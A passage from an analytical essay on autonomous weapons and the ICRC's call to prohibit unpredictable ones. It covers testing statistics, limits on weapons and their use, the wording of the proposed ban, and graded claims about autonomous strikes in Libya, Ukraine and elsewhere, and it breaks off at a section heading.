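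Some programs keep learning after activation. Most developers of civilian systems finish training before use, because combining the two leads to more errors. Microsoft released a chatbot in 2016 that kept learning from its users and soon produced extremist messages. The ICRC concluded that if a system keeps learning after testing, the tests are no longer meaningful, because the program has changed since then. The organization found it hard to see how such a weapon could ever pass a legal review.

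Finally, weapons can affect one another. A swarm of ten drones contains 45 pairs, and a swarm of a hundred contains 4,950. If each drone adjusts to the others, the group may behave in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal. The ICRC mentions a parallel in financial markets, where automated trading systems have caused "flash crashes" that the traders supervising them could neither predict nor stop in time. The ICRC (2016) had already warned delegates in Geneva that swarms, greater mobility and greater adaptability would make weapons less predictable and could undermine the validity of tests.

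A weapon with fixed, simple rules is unpredictable only because of its surroundings and attempts to deceive it, and its users can often estimate how serious these problems are. Learned models, learning after activation and interaction within swarms also make the weapon's internal process harder to understand, which makes it harder to know how likely different outcomes are.

### A worked example with invented numbers

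Suppose that an autonomous weapon searches an area for military trucks. Each time it encounters a civilian vehicle, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will wrongly strike it. This figure and the others in the example are invented. If the chance of a wrong strike in one encounter is p, and the weapon encounters N civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one wrong strike is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The number of encounters, N, depends on the mission. It equals f × A × T, where f is the number of new civilian vehicles that appear in each square kilometre every hour, A is the area in square kilometres and T is the duration in hours. The table applies both formulas to four missions with the same weapon.

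| Mission | New vehicles per km² per hour | Area (km²) | Hours | Encounters | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short search in open country | 1 | 25 | 2 | 50 | 4.9% |
| The same in a larger area | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 18% |
| Larger area, ten times as long | 1 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 86% |
| Short search near a town | 40 | 25 | 2 | 2,000 | 86% |

The risk rises from about one in twenty to more than six in seven without any change to the weapon. A manufacturer's claim that the weapon is right 99.9 per cent of the time would be true in every row. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the error rate per encounter would have to be about one in 5,000 for the first mission and one in 200,000 for the last two.

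The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out genuine targets, although a munition that destroys itself in its first strike might hit a military truck before it makes a mistake. A weapon with many missiles could make more than one mistake, and would average two in 2,000 encounters.

The model also treats each encounter as independent, but real errors tend to have causes that make them cluster. Suppose that the weapon makes mistakes only because a certain make of van matches its target profile, and that one civilian vehicle in a thousand is of that make. The weapon would make no mistakes in a district without such vans, but it might strike one after another in a district where a bakery uses a fleet of them. The average error rate of 0.1 per cent would be correct for the country as a whole but badly wrong for both districts. An enemy who learned about the vans could cause more mistakes by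 choosing what the weapon encounters.

A human crew would also make mistakes over 2,000 encounters, perhaps more of them, and the example doesn't show whether the crew or the autonomous weapon would do better. The ICRC acknowledges that the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that greater precision could lead to less harm, but it calls claims of reduced risk to civilians contentious without supporting evidence. A comparison has to cover whole missions in similar surroundings, because the error rate for a single encounter reveals little about either the crew or the weapon.

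### What 300 successful tests would prove

The 0.1 per cent in the example came from nowhere, whereas an army would have to get its figure from tests. Suppose that testers drive 300 civilian vehicles past the weapon and it strikes none of them. It is tempting to conclude that the error rate is close to zero. But if the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore, the tests show only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n tests without failure is about 3 divided by n.)

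A rate of 1 per cent, ten times the rate in the example, would produce a 39 per cent chance of a wrong strike over the 50 encounters of the shortest mission. Testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, and about 600,000 to show that it is below one in 200,000. Better engineering doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because the safer a weapon is, the more tests it takes to show how safe it is.

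Even this limited result holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. Tests with three hundred vehicles on a dry range in daylight provide no statistical evidence about the same weapon in snow, in a country with different vans, or against an enemy who uses decoys. More generally, the ICRC says that testers cannot try every possible input and don't know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. For self-driving cars, collecting enough data on rare situations may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving, and armies have no comparable everyday use of their weapons to collect data from.

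Computer simulations can increase the number of tests cheaply, but their designers must know beforehand which situations are critical and recreate them faithfully. Somebody also has to check the simulation against reality, which brings back the original problem. A percentage displayed by the software cannot replace testing. The ICRC asks what it means for the reliability of a car's system if it labels an object "94% pedestrian", and whether 99.9% would be enough. The number expresses how well the image fits the model's categories, and it can be high for an image unlike anything in the training data.

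Explanations can reveal some faults that tests miss. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them could do well on pictures of both animals against their usual backgrounds. Someone who saw which parts of each picture it relied on would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake. The ICRC judged in 2019 that efforts to explain neural networks in this way were at an early stage. It also doubted how far trust gained from studying known examples could extend to the possibly infinite variety of inputs in the field. Better methods could make a weapon more predictable in the narrow sense and so help its designers reduce the error rate, but a commander could not use them to find out which vehicles will use a road tomorrow.

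Testing is still worth doing despite these difficulties, because it can rule out bad weapons and show where a good one fails. But testers have to report the conditions of the test along with the result, and the weapon's users then have to stay within those conditions. In 2016 the ICRC noted that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons and no agreed level of predictability and reliability that they had to reach.

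### What the ethics report added

The ICRC's 2018 report had instead based its case for limits on use on the connection between a person's intention and what the weapon then does. An officer who aims a gun intends to destroy a specific armoured vehicle, while one who activates an autonomous weapon intends to destroy whatever fits a description within a certain area and period. The wider those boundaries are, the less a person has decided the result.

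Predictability helps keep that connection close, since people can intend a result only if they can foresee it. The ICRC therefore looked at what makes a result foreseeable in practice, namely the weapon's task and type of target, where it operates, how far it can move and how long it stays active. It also saw a strong case for constant supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off, because the surroundings may change at any moment after activation.

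The ICRC's deepest concern, which predictability could not remove, was that autonomous weapons could kill people without a human deciding to kill them. A weapon that identified and killed enemy soldiers with perfect consistency would be highly predictable, but it would attack whenever its sensor readings fit the profile, whereas a soldier can decide to spare an enemy he may lawfully kill. Many who share this concern believe that killing people without such a decision violates their dignity, however accurate the machine is. The ICRC considered this objection most acute for weapons that target people directly and thought it might rule them out altogether. Limits on targets are therefore justified both by the need for predictability and, separately, by this ethical objection.

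### Limits on the weapon

Engineers outside the armed forces had long dealt with dangerous machines by limiting what they can do. The ICRC examined an American standard for industrial robots that requires limits on a robot's movement, barriers or cages to keep people away, and an emergency stop that overrides every other control. Armed forces had adopted similar measures for their autonomous weapons. SIPRI researchers had counted 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition, most of which attacked only objects and operated autonomously for short periods.

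*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) grouped these measures into three sets, which restrict the weapon, its surroundings, and how people interact with it. Two of the report's four writers worked at the ICRC and two at SIPRI, but it presented their own views, not the official position of either organisation. It proposed two general requirements, that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment and must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack.

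Some limits on the weapon itself restrict its targets. A target profile that matches only tanks leaves less room for error than one that matches trucks, and designers can add a list of protected buildings the weapon must not strike. Other limits restrict where the weapon may operate, how long it may stay active, and how many munitions it can release. Fail-safe mechanisms deactivate or destroy the weapon if it leaves its permitted area or malfunctions.

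In the worked example, a narrower profile lowers p, and limits on area and duration lower N, so together they reduce the unpredictability that comes from changing surroundings. Limits can also reduce some of the unpredictability that comes from the weapon itself. Designers can freeze the software before use so that the weapon cannot learn after activation, and can avoid machine learning in the functions that select and attack targets. The ICRC had doubted in its ethics report that targeting based on machine learning was acceptable, and Boulanin and colleagues list excluding unpredictable or unexplainable AI among the possible measures. A cap on the number of weapons that operate together would restrict what can happen within a swarm.

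Deception remains a problem because an enemy can imitate a narrow target profile as well as a wide one, and perhaps more easily if he knows exactly what it contains. A profile alone also cannot keep up with changes in legal protection, as Boulanin and colleagues note. Fail-safes don't solve either problem, because a weapon that strikes a decoy, or a truck that has just been handed over to refugees, is working as designed and nothing triggers the fail-safe.

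### Limits on the surroundings

Armed forces can also change what the weapon encounters. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, they can use fences, signs and loudspeakers. In the example, this lowers f, the number of civilian vehicles that appear. If f really falls to zero, the weapon cannot strike a civilian vehicle even if its classifier is poor, which no software improvement could guarantee.

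Such limits mean that fewer of the weapon's possible mistakes would harm civilians, but they do not make the process inside it more predictable. They may be enough for a weapon guarding a stretch of ocean, though friendly forces in the area could still be at risk. Control over the surroundings also makes tests more informative, because a commander can choose a place that resembles the one where the weapon was tested.

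This set of limits depends on a degree of control that armies seldom have. The enemy won't respect the fence and can place decoys inside it, and civilians may enter because they need water or want to go home. Armies fenced off anti-personnel minefields and put up warning signs, but these measures failed to protect civilians, and many states eventually prohibited the mines. Boulanin and colleagues accept that civilians will be hard to keep out of populated areas, and they insist that an exclusion zone doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful. An order to leave also doesn't make those who remain lawful targets.

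### Limits through supervision

Limits on the weapon and its surroundings protect only against problems that people foresaw, but supervision can deal with the others. A person watching the weapon's video feed may notice that a tank is made of plywood, that a crew is surrendering, or that a swarm has begun to behave oddly, and can then stop the attack. The ICRC says this requires the supervisor to understand the situation throughout, have enough time to act, and have either a working connection to the weapon or direct access to its controls.

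In the worked example, if supervisors caught nine out of ten wrong strikes before they happened, the rate of wrong strikes would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent per encounter, and the risk over 2,000 encounters would drop from 86 to 18 per cent. The army would reduce the risk further, to 4.9 per cent, by returning to the short search in open country, even without a supervisor. Nine out of ten is a generous assumption, given the record of air-defence crews.

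Supervision has practical limits too. The delay between a person's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues, and an enemy can jam the communications link. Underwater, there may be no link. In missile defence, a supervisor may be unable to prevent a first mistake and able only to prevent a second.

Supervision is also harder with large numbers of weapons. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one additional safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of a hundred such drones would need 201. Few armies would accept this requirement, since one purpose of autonomy is to let fewer people operate more weapons. The rule may be too cautious for simple machines, but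 any rule that requires fewer people gives each of them more to watch, so supervision is weakest against the unpredictability that arises within swarms.

### How the limits work together

Each set of limits covers some of the risk that the others leave. A gun on a warship may have a narrow target profile, a warning to civilian aircraft to stay away, and a sailor who can switch it off. If an airliner fits the profile, the warning may have kept it at a distance, and if the warning fails, the sailor may recognise it. These safeguards protect best when they fail for different reasons. They protect much less if the sailor sees only the weapon's own classification, because a misclassification can then defeat both the profile and the sailor's check.

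Boulanin and colleagues say the right combination depends on the weapon, the place, and its users' abilities, so they do not prescribe a fixed one. A short mission at sea might require little supervision, while a long one on land might require a great deal. They are firmer about when people must exercise control. In their view, earlier planning decisions can contribute but cannot substitute for measures at the point of use that allow people to judge a specific attack. Their view rules out the strongest version of distributed control, in which a sound process before launch would be sufficient.

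They leave open how much certainty is "reasonable". The worked example suggests that a single number would be hard to defend, since a 5 per cent risk of hitting one civilian vehicle might be excessive in an attack on a supply truck but acceptable in an attack on a missile launcher about to fire at a city. The law already requires commanders to weigh the risk to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. They can do this only if they have some idea of the risk, and shortening the mission or shrinking the area reduces the risk without showing how large it was to begin with.

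Tests and traffic data can give a rough estimate of the risk from a weapon with fixed rules in a well-surveyed area, but not from a weapon that changes its own targeting rules after the tests. A commander could still use the second kind safely in a place with no civilians, provided it stayed there, but anywhere else he would be limiting a risk without knowing its size. In 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to keep limits of the kind described here for those that remained lawful.

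## The ICRC's 2021 call to prohibit unpredictable weapons

Peter Maurer, who was then president of the ICRC, presented this request to diplomats in an online briefing on 12 May 2021. In its written position, the ICRC recommended binding rules that would:

- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used" so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained";
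- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
- restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which people use them, and by requiring effective supervision.

The ICRC proposes measures such as fencing off the area or posting a supervisor only for weapons that neither prohibition covers. Under these rules, a state could not keep a weapon that is unpredictable by design by adopting such measures.

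The ICRC had voiced concern about autonomous weapons since 2011 and had urged states to agree on limits since 2015. In March 2019 the ICRC (2019) told the Group of Governmental Experts that existing law already required some limits and that human control was also ethically necessary. But it left open whether states should write the limits into a treaty, adopt them as policy or share good practice. The ICRC (2021) said in the background paper to its new position that it was now convinced the limits should be binding law, although political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could help too. It had earlier proposed regulating predictability, along with targets, duration and supervision, but it now wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

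Paul Scharre, who had helped draft the 2012 US directive, expected many states to follow the ICRC's lead. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, he called its approach nuanced and said it drew on both the campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and the US government, which pointed to existing law. The German researcher Frank Sauer called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's stance had greatly influenced the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed both the call for new law and the structure of the proposed rules. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the Geneva talks, states were already moving towards a "two-tier" structure that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

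The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also proposed two tiers, but it wanted to prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, while the ICRC's test is whether people can foresee and account for what a weapon does. The ICRC did, however, tell the Group in August 2021 that new rules should retain sufficient human control and judgement. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which proposes treaty language, explains that the law requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily over the weapon itself at every stage. A treaty on these lines could omit the disputed phrase "human control", but it would need a workable meaning for "unpredictable". Scharre foresaw in 2021 that the debate would turn to the meaning of that word.

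### From unpredictability to an indiscriminate weapon

The ICRC's argument starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, time or place of a strike. Every autonomous weapon is therefore unpredictable to a degree, as the ICRC (2019) had told states in a working paper. This cannot justify a prohibition by itself, since it applies equally to a Phalanx gun on a warship, which the ICRC would only restrict. The ICRC must also explain why some weapons are too unpredictable.

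According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon becomes more unpredictable as its range of targets and the length of its mission increase, and the setting also matters. Machine learning can add unpredictability to the design itself. People may then be unable to work out how the weapon selects its targets, regardless of where it is used.

In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer asked his audience to imagine an autonomous weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like soldiers' transport vehicles. It begins to strike all the buses over a wide area, and its user cannot switch it off. If the commander had known about the confusion, he could have kept the weapon away from bus routes or chosen another one. A commander who does not know what triggers the weapon cannot tell which places or times to avoid, so he cannot direct it at a specific military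 objective or limit its effects, both of which the law requires.

Customary law prohibits weapons that, in their normal or expected circumstances of use, nobody can direct at a specific military objective or limit in their effects as the law requires. The ICRC concludes that some autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate and already unlawful. If a weapon is opaque, neither the officials who review it before adoption nor the people who use it can determine whether it is lawful. After a strike, nobody can explain why the weapon hit a particular person or object, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account for a violation.

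The ICRC asks for a prohibition and not just restrictions because a commander cannot choose adequate limits for an unknown fault, except by using the weapon where there is nothing for it to harm. Limits on place and time work when the commander knows roughly what could go wrong, such as a sensor confusing buses with troop carriers.

The last step is the most open to challenge, because it moves from what people know about a weapon to what the weapon is. An opaque weapon might strike only tanks, even though nobody can verify this in advance. The ICRC can reply that the law places its duties on people, who have to judge an attack before they launch it. A soldier who fires blindly into a village has not directed his fire at the enemy, even if by luck he hits only enemy soldiers. This reply is convincing as an account of an unlawful attack but less so as an account of a weapon's nature, since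 more testing could make the same weapon predictable without any change to its software. The argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps changing its targeting rules after activation, because the rules it was tested with may no longer be the ones it uses.

The ICRC's more recent language is also more cautious in places than its conclusion. Its October 2025 position paper says that opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature, but the summary it added in December says that it "potentially" does so. The paper also says that people can know the behaviour of complex swarms only through probability distributions that depend on the expected surroundings. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such weapons, and concludes that they would "likely" be indiscriminate.

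If this passage means that probabilities are never good enough, the same objection would apply to artillery, because a gunner knows how widely his shells scatter but not where the next one will land. A better reason for concern is that the probabilities for a swarm may come from tests that do not resemble the battlefield. That is a reason to demand better evidence, and to prohibit the swarm if nobody can supply it.

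### The wording of the prohibition

The ICRC has described the prohibition in slightly different words since 2021.

| Text | What people must be able to foresee and account for | Covers design or use | Verbs joined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of May 2021 | Effects | Both | "and" |
| Draft treaty language of March 2024 | Functioning and effects | Both | "and" |
| Position paper of 2025, part on indiscriminate weapons | Effects | Design | "and" |
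| December 2025 revision, part on indiscriminate attacks | Effects | Use | "and" |
| December 2025 revision, final recommendations | Functioning and effects | Both | "and" |
| December 2025 revision, summary | Functioning and effects | Not stated | "or" |

#### "Designed or used"

One clause in the ICRC's 2021 wording covers both weapons that are unpredictable by design, such as one that rewrites its target profile in flight, and weapons that become unpredictable through use. Even a simple munition with fixed rules can become unpredictable if a commander releases it over a town without finding out what traffic to expect.

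An objection to this combination predates the ICRC's position. In *A Reply to the Critics*, Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of blurring the difference between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and the unlawful use of otherwise lawful weapons. A ban on a design binds manufacturers, weapons reviewers and exporters before any war begins, while a ban on a manner of use binds the commander who chooses where and when to activate the weapon. The 2024 draft would prohibit states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using weapons that fail its test. These prohibitions make sense for a weapon with an unacceptable design, but they fit the munition over the town badly, because almost any munition could be misused in this way and a state cannot sensibly be required to destroy its whole stock.

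The 2025 paper largely meets Schmitt's objection by treating weapons and attacks in separate parts. The part on indiscriminate weapons recommends prohibiting weapons "designed in such a manner" that people cannot foresee their effects, and is the same on this point in the October and December versions. The ICRC still recommends a ban on unpredictable use, which appears a few pages later in the December version, in the part on indiscriminate attacks. Its final recommendations cover both design and use. If states adopted only the sentence on design, the new prohibition would not cover the munition over the town. Existing law on indiscriminate attacks would still apply to it, along with any restrictions that states had agreed.

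#### "Sufficiently"

The 2021 position does not define how much foresight is sufficient. The 2024 draft's explanatory note says that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". In the December revision, the ICRC says users must know enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that they are not launching an indiscriminate attack. On this reading, how much users must know depends on where the weapon will operate, and they need to know less if it will operate over an empty sea than if it will operate near a road.

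The ICRC also says users must understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather, malfunction, tampering or enemy deception could affect the result. It compares this with a laser-guided bomb, which is not an autonomous weapon. People who use one must know that a smokescreen can defeat its guidance, or they cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

These explanations make the standard less vague, but two honest governments could still disagree about whether the same test results provide reasonable certainty. Other vague terms in the law of war, such as "excessive", mostly govern individual attacks, where a court can examine what a commander knew at the time. With a ban on a type of weapon, however, engineers need to know what is prohibited before production begins. The ICRC itself says in its 2024 submission that the prohibitions should be as clear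 and well defined as possible.

A treaty could reduce the disagreement by naming clear cases. The most obvious is a weapon whose targeting rules change after activation, an example the ICRC gives repeatedly. Disagreement over opaque weapons with fixed software would be harder to settle this way, and negotiators could probably do no better than a general standard with some agreed requirements for evidence.

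#### "Understood, predicted and explained"

The three verbs overlap, but different people need each ability most. Reviewers must understand a weapon to approve it, commanders must predict its effects before they activate it, and investigators must be able to explain a strike afterwards. Under the usual wording, the ban covers a weapon if people lack any one of these abilities, because they then cannot do all three.

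The December summary replaces "and" with "or", describing weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or explain". This may narrow the ban, although it appears to widen it, because in ordinary English someone who cannot read, write or swim can do none of these things. Read literally, the summary covers only weapons that people can neither sufficiently understand nor predict nor explain. The munition over the town would not be covered, since people understand its rules and could explain each strike afterwards, even though they cannot predict the result. An opaque weapon with a well-measured error rate might not be covered either.

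The ICRC probably did not intend this. It describes the December changes as an added summary and "various editorial updates", and its final recommendations keep "and". The 2024 draft is clearer because it requires that a user be able "both" to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function and to predict and limit its effects. The ban applies if the user fails at either. Negotiators could avoid the ambiguity by stating what users must be able to do instead of what they cannot do.

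The word "functioning" in the 2024 draft changes the meaning more than the conjunction does. Under the 2021 wording, a manufacturer could argue that an opaque weapon is acceptable because its effects are well known. The 2024 draft also requires an explanation of how the weapon works, including what will trigger it.

### The prohibition of weapons that target people

A sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line could be perfectly predictable, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover it, but the ICRC would still prohibit it because it targets people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from anti-personnel mines. Sentry guns at some borders already picked out people by themselves, but a person had to authorise each shot. Commercial developers had offered versions that would not need authorisation.

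One reason for the ban is that a person's legal protection depends on conduct and intention, which a target profile captures poorly. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own gain keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so. There is also no agreed sign of surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it only as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier can become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and so violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

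The other reason is the ethical objection from the ICRC's 2018 report, that such weapons would kill people without a human deciding to kill them. In 2021 the ICRC called this "death by algorithm". *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges arguments that condemn these weapons because they are not human. Some hold that a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, and others that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. This challenge is relevant to the ICRC's ethical case against targeting people, but it has little bearing on the proposed prohibition of unpredictable weapons, which depends on what the user knows and would apply even if machines were capable of compassion.

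The ethical case also fits poorly with the line the ICRC draws between people and military objects as targets. Maurer named tanks among the typical military objects that autonomous weapons might still attack, and a tank usually has a crew. The ICRC says its ethical concerns extend to all autonomous weapons that endanger people and are most acute when people are the direct targets. This is a difference of degree, since crew members killed in an attack on a tank also die on the basis of a target profile. The legal case explains the line better, because a tank remains a military object for much longer than a soldier remains a lawful target.

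### Does existing law already prohibit unpredictable weapons?

The ICRC sees a need for a new treaty even if customary law already prohibits unpredictable weapons as indiscriminate, mainly because states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. A treaty would establish a common reading and make clear which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate. The ICRC acknowledges that some states consider national measures sufficient, but it fears that without specific rules, new practices will gradually weaken the protection people have now.

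The history of mines supports this reply. In 1907, states agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea, including some that required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted land mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states judged even these insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned these mines in 1997. General principles had not settled what a state could do with a particular weapon. After the ban, the number of mine victims fell greatly. But the ICRC concedes that some military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. A treaty on autonomous weapons could meet the same resistance, so the ICRC prefers to act before armies come to depend on them. Its model is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had fielded the weapon.

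A new prohibition that covered only weapons that are already unlawful would add only clarity, and the ICRC could not use existing law to justify a wider one. Its wording does appear to go further in one respect, because a weapon that reliably hits only military targets, but whose individual choices nobody can explain, would probably fail the ICRC's test without being indiscriminate. The ICRC is entitled to propose such a rule, and notes that disarmament treaties have often prohibited weapons that general law did not absolutely forbid. But it has to defend that part of the ban on grounds of accountability or caution, and governments can reject those grounds without rejecting the law they have already accepted.

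The ICRC says that the new limits would add to existing law without replacing any of it. Negotiators could write this into the treaty, since some governments might worry that the treaty would weaken older rules by implying that anything it does not mention is allowed.

### A predictable weapon that nobody can explain

Suppose that an opaque image classifier, with its software frozen, makes 3 mistakes in 30,000 realistic tests with civilian vehicles. Its error rate is about 0.01 per cent, so the risk of a wrong strike over 50 encounters is about 0.5 per cent. A second weapon follows a short list of rules that any officer can read, but it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of encounters. Its risk over 50 encounters is 39 per cent, so a commander who cares only about sparing civilians would choose the classifier. These figures are invented, but they show that an explainable weapon may be far more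 dangerous than an opaque one.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, takes what he calls a cautiously critical view of the weight that the ICRC and the US Department of Defense give to explanation. He thinks that how well people and machines work together matters far more for the responsible use of military AI. He also warns that an explanation can do harm by creating the impression that a system is unlikely to make mistakes. The case of the Patriot crews, who trusted a classification based on explicit rules, makes this danger plausible. Wood does not oppose explainable AI but warns against overvaluing it.

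A good test record still cannot replace an explanation of how a classifier works, because a classifier can rely on the wrong feature, as one did when it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Someone who knows what a classifier relies on can judge how far to trust a record of 3 mistakes in 30,000 tests when the battlefield differs from the test range.

For these reasons, the prohibition is easiest to defend if it is mainly about prediction. A lack of explanation should count heavily against a weapon when its makers cannot show the conditions under which its test results hold. It seems too strict to ban an otherwise predictable weapon just because nobody can trace each decision through its software, and the word "sufficiently" allows a more lenient reading. The 2024 draft leaves less room for leniency because it has no such qualifier and lists explanation as a separate requirement.

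The ICRC's test concerns only what a weapon's own users and reviewers can foresee. An army may keep that knowledge secret, which weakens the related military objection that a predictable weapon is easier for the enemy to outwit. Commanders also have reasons to want predictable weapons, since one that behaves unexpectedly can strike friendly troops or escalate a conflict.

### Would autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people?

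Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that machines could comply with the law of war better than people do. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, prohibiting or restricting them could lead to more civilian deaths.

In its background paper, the ICRC replies that because a person activates every autonomous weapon, the right comparison is between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This follows from the ICRC's reading of the law, under which a machine can neither comply with the law nor violate it. An officer deciding how to attack has to ask which weapon would expose civilians to less danger.

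Changing the comparison can reverse the result, because people can use the same technology and still choose the target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crew with an ordinary camera wrongly strikes 5 targets in 100, and an autonomous weapon with excellent recognition software wrongly strikes 3. If a crew controlled the weapon remotely and the software warned them about doubtful targets, they might wrongly strike only 1. The autonomous weapon would then be better than the crew with the ordinary camera but worse than the best available alternative. Maurer made a similar point when he said that the ICRC's recommendations would not stop armed forces from using new technology to increase precision or improve human decisions.

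If members of the assisted crew simply approve whatever the software proposes, they will make the same 3 mistakes it does, and experiments on automation bias show that this can happen. Jamming may also cut the link to a remotely controlled weapon, in which case the alternative to an autonomous weapon could be an artillery barrage or no attack at all. The ICRC lists the ability to fight without communications among the military benefits that supporters of autonomous weapons claim, along with speed, greater numbers and closing off an area without stationing soldiers there.

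In its reply, the ICRC therefore corrects the question without answering it. It asserts that autonomous weapons make existing difficulties worse because their users know less about the eventual target, time and place. It also says that these weapons reduce precision and accuracy. Knowing less about a strike is a serious disadvantage, but it does not necessarily mean that the strike will harm more civilians. A person who chooses a specific target can still misidentify it, as the captain of the Vincennes did. Whether the user's ignorance outweighs the machine's advantages is an empirical question, and the ICRC offers no measurements that would answer it.

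Supporters of autonomous weapons can also accept the ICRC's comparison and still make their case. Shany (2025) reports in *Programmed to Obey* their claim that autonomous weapons could outperform human-operated weapon systems and cause less collateral harm, which already compares one kind of weapon with another. They would still need evidence that covers both assisted and unassisted crews.

The need for such evidence weakens their argument against prohibiting unpredictable weapons. To show that a weapon will make fewer mistakes, its supporters must be able to estimate how many it will make where an army intends to use it, and anyone who can do this has largely shown that its effects are predictable. If nobody can make the estimate, the promise of fewer mistakes is a guess. The argument is stronger against the ICRC's proposed restrictions, which would limit autonomous weapons to targets that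 are military objectives by nature and to places without civilians. These limits could rule out a well-tested weapon even if it might strike military trucks in an area with civilians more accurately than any crew could.

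## Autonomous targeting in war, 2020 to 2026

Claims that autonomous weapons make more or fewer mistakes than people need evidence from real wars. The wars in Libya, Ukraine and Gaza have provided some since 2020, but most of it concerns the more basic question of whether a machine chose the target at all.

The table grades the main claims. "Documented" means outsiders have examined equipment or records that support the claim. "Reported" means journalists or researchers describe it based on accounts from witnesses or officials, but outsiders cannot fully check it. "Alleged" means it relies on the word of one or two people, or on a text that can be read another way.

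| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| A Kargu-2 drone chose and attacked people by itself in Libya in 2020 | Alleged |
| Azerbaijan used munitions that can hunt radars by themselves in 2020 | Documented, but not whether they chose their targets |
| Drones in Ukraine lose contact with their operators and still pursue the targets those operators picked | Documented |
| Ukrainian drones chose and killed Russian soldiers in 2024 | Alleged |
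| Russian V2U drones have chosen their own targets since 2025 | Reported |
| A Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 had chosen its own final target | Reported |
| Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target that the Lavender software proposed | Reported |
| Forces used AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war | Reported, with little detail |

### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

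In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described fighting in Libya between forces allied with the Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, and those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the panel, operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

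The panel's wording does not establish that a robot killed people on its own, although some news reports took it to mean that this had happened for the first time. The "or" leaves open which weapon carried out the attacks, and the remark about programming describes what the weapons could do, not what they did in a particular strike. A press article in the ICRC's collection points out that a person can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, and that the panel never stated outright that one had killed anybody. The panel wrote only that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties under attack from both kinds of weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly treats the episode as a possible use of autonomous weapons. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously,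 though the company had an obvious interest in denying it.

Radar-hunting munitions have a longer history, but it is no easier to tell whether they were used autonomously. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2016 and again in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. A Harop can home in on radar emissions by itself, or an operator can steer it using its camera. Film of a Harop hitting an air-defence battery does not show which method was used. Such a strike raises fewer legal concerns than the Libyan case, because a military radar is a military objective by nature.

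### Drones that finish a strike a person began

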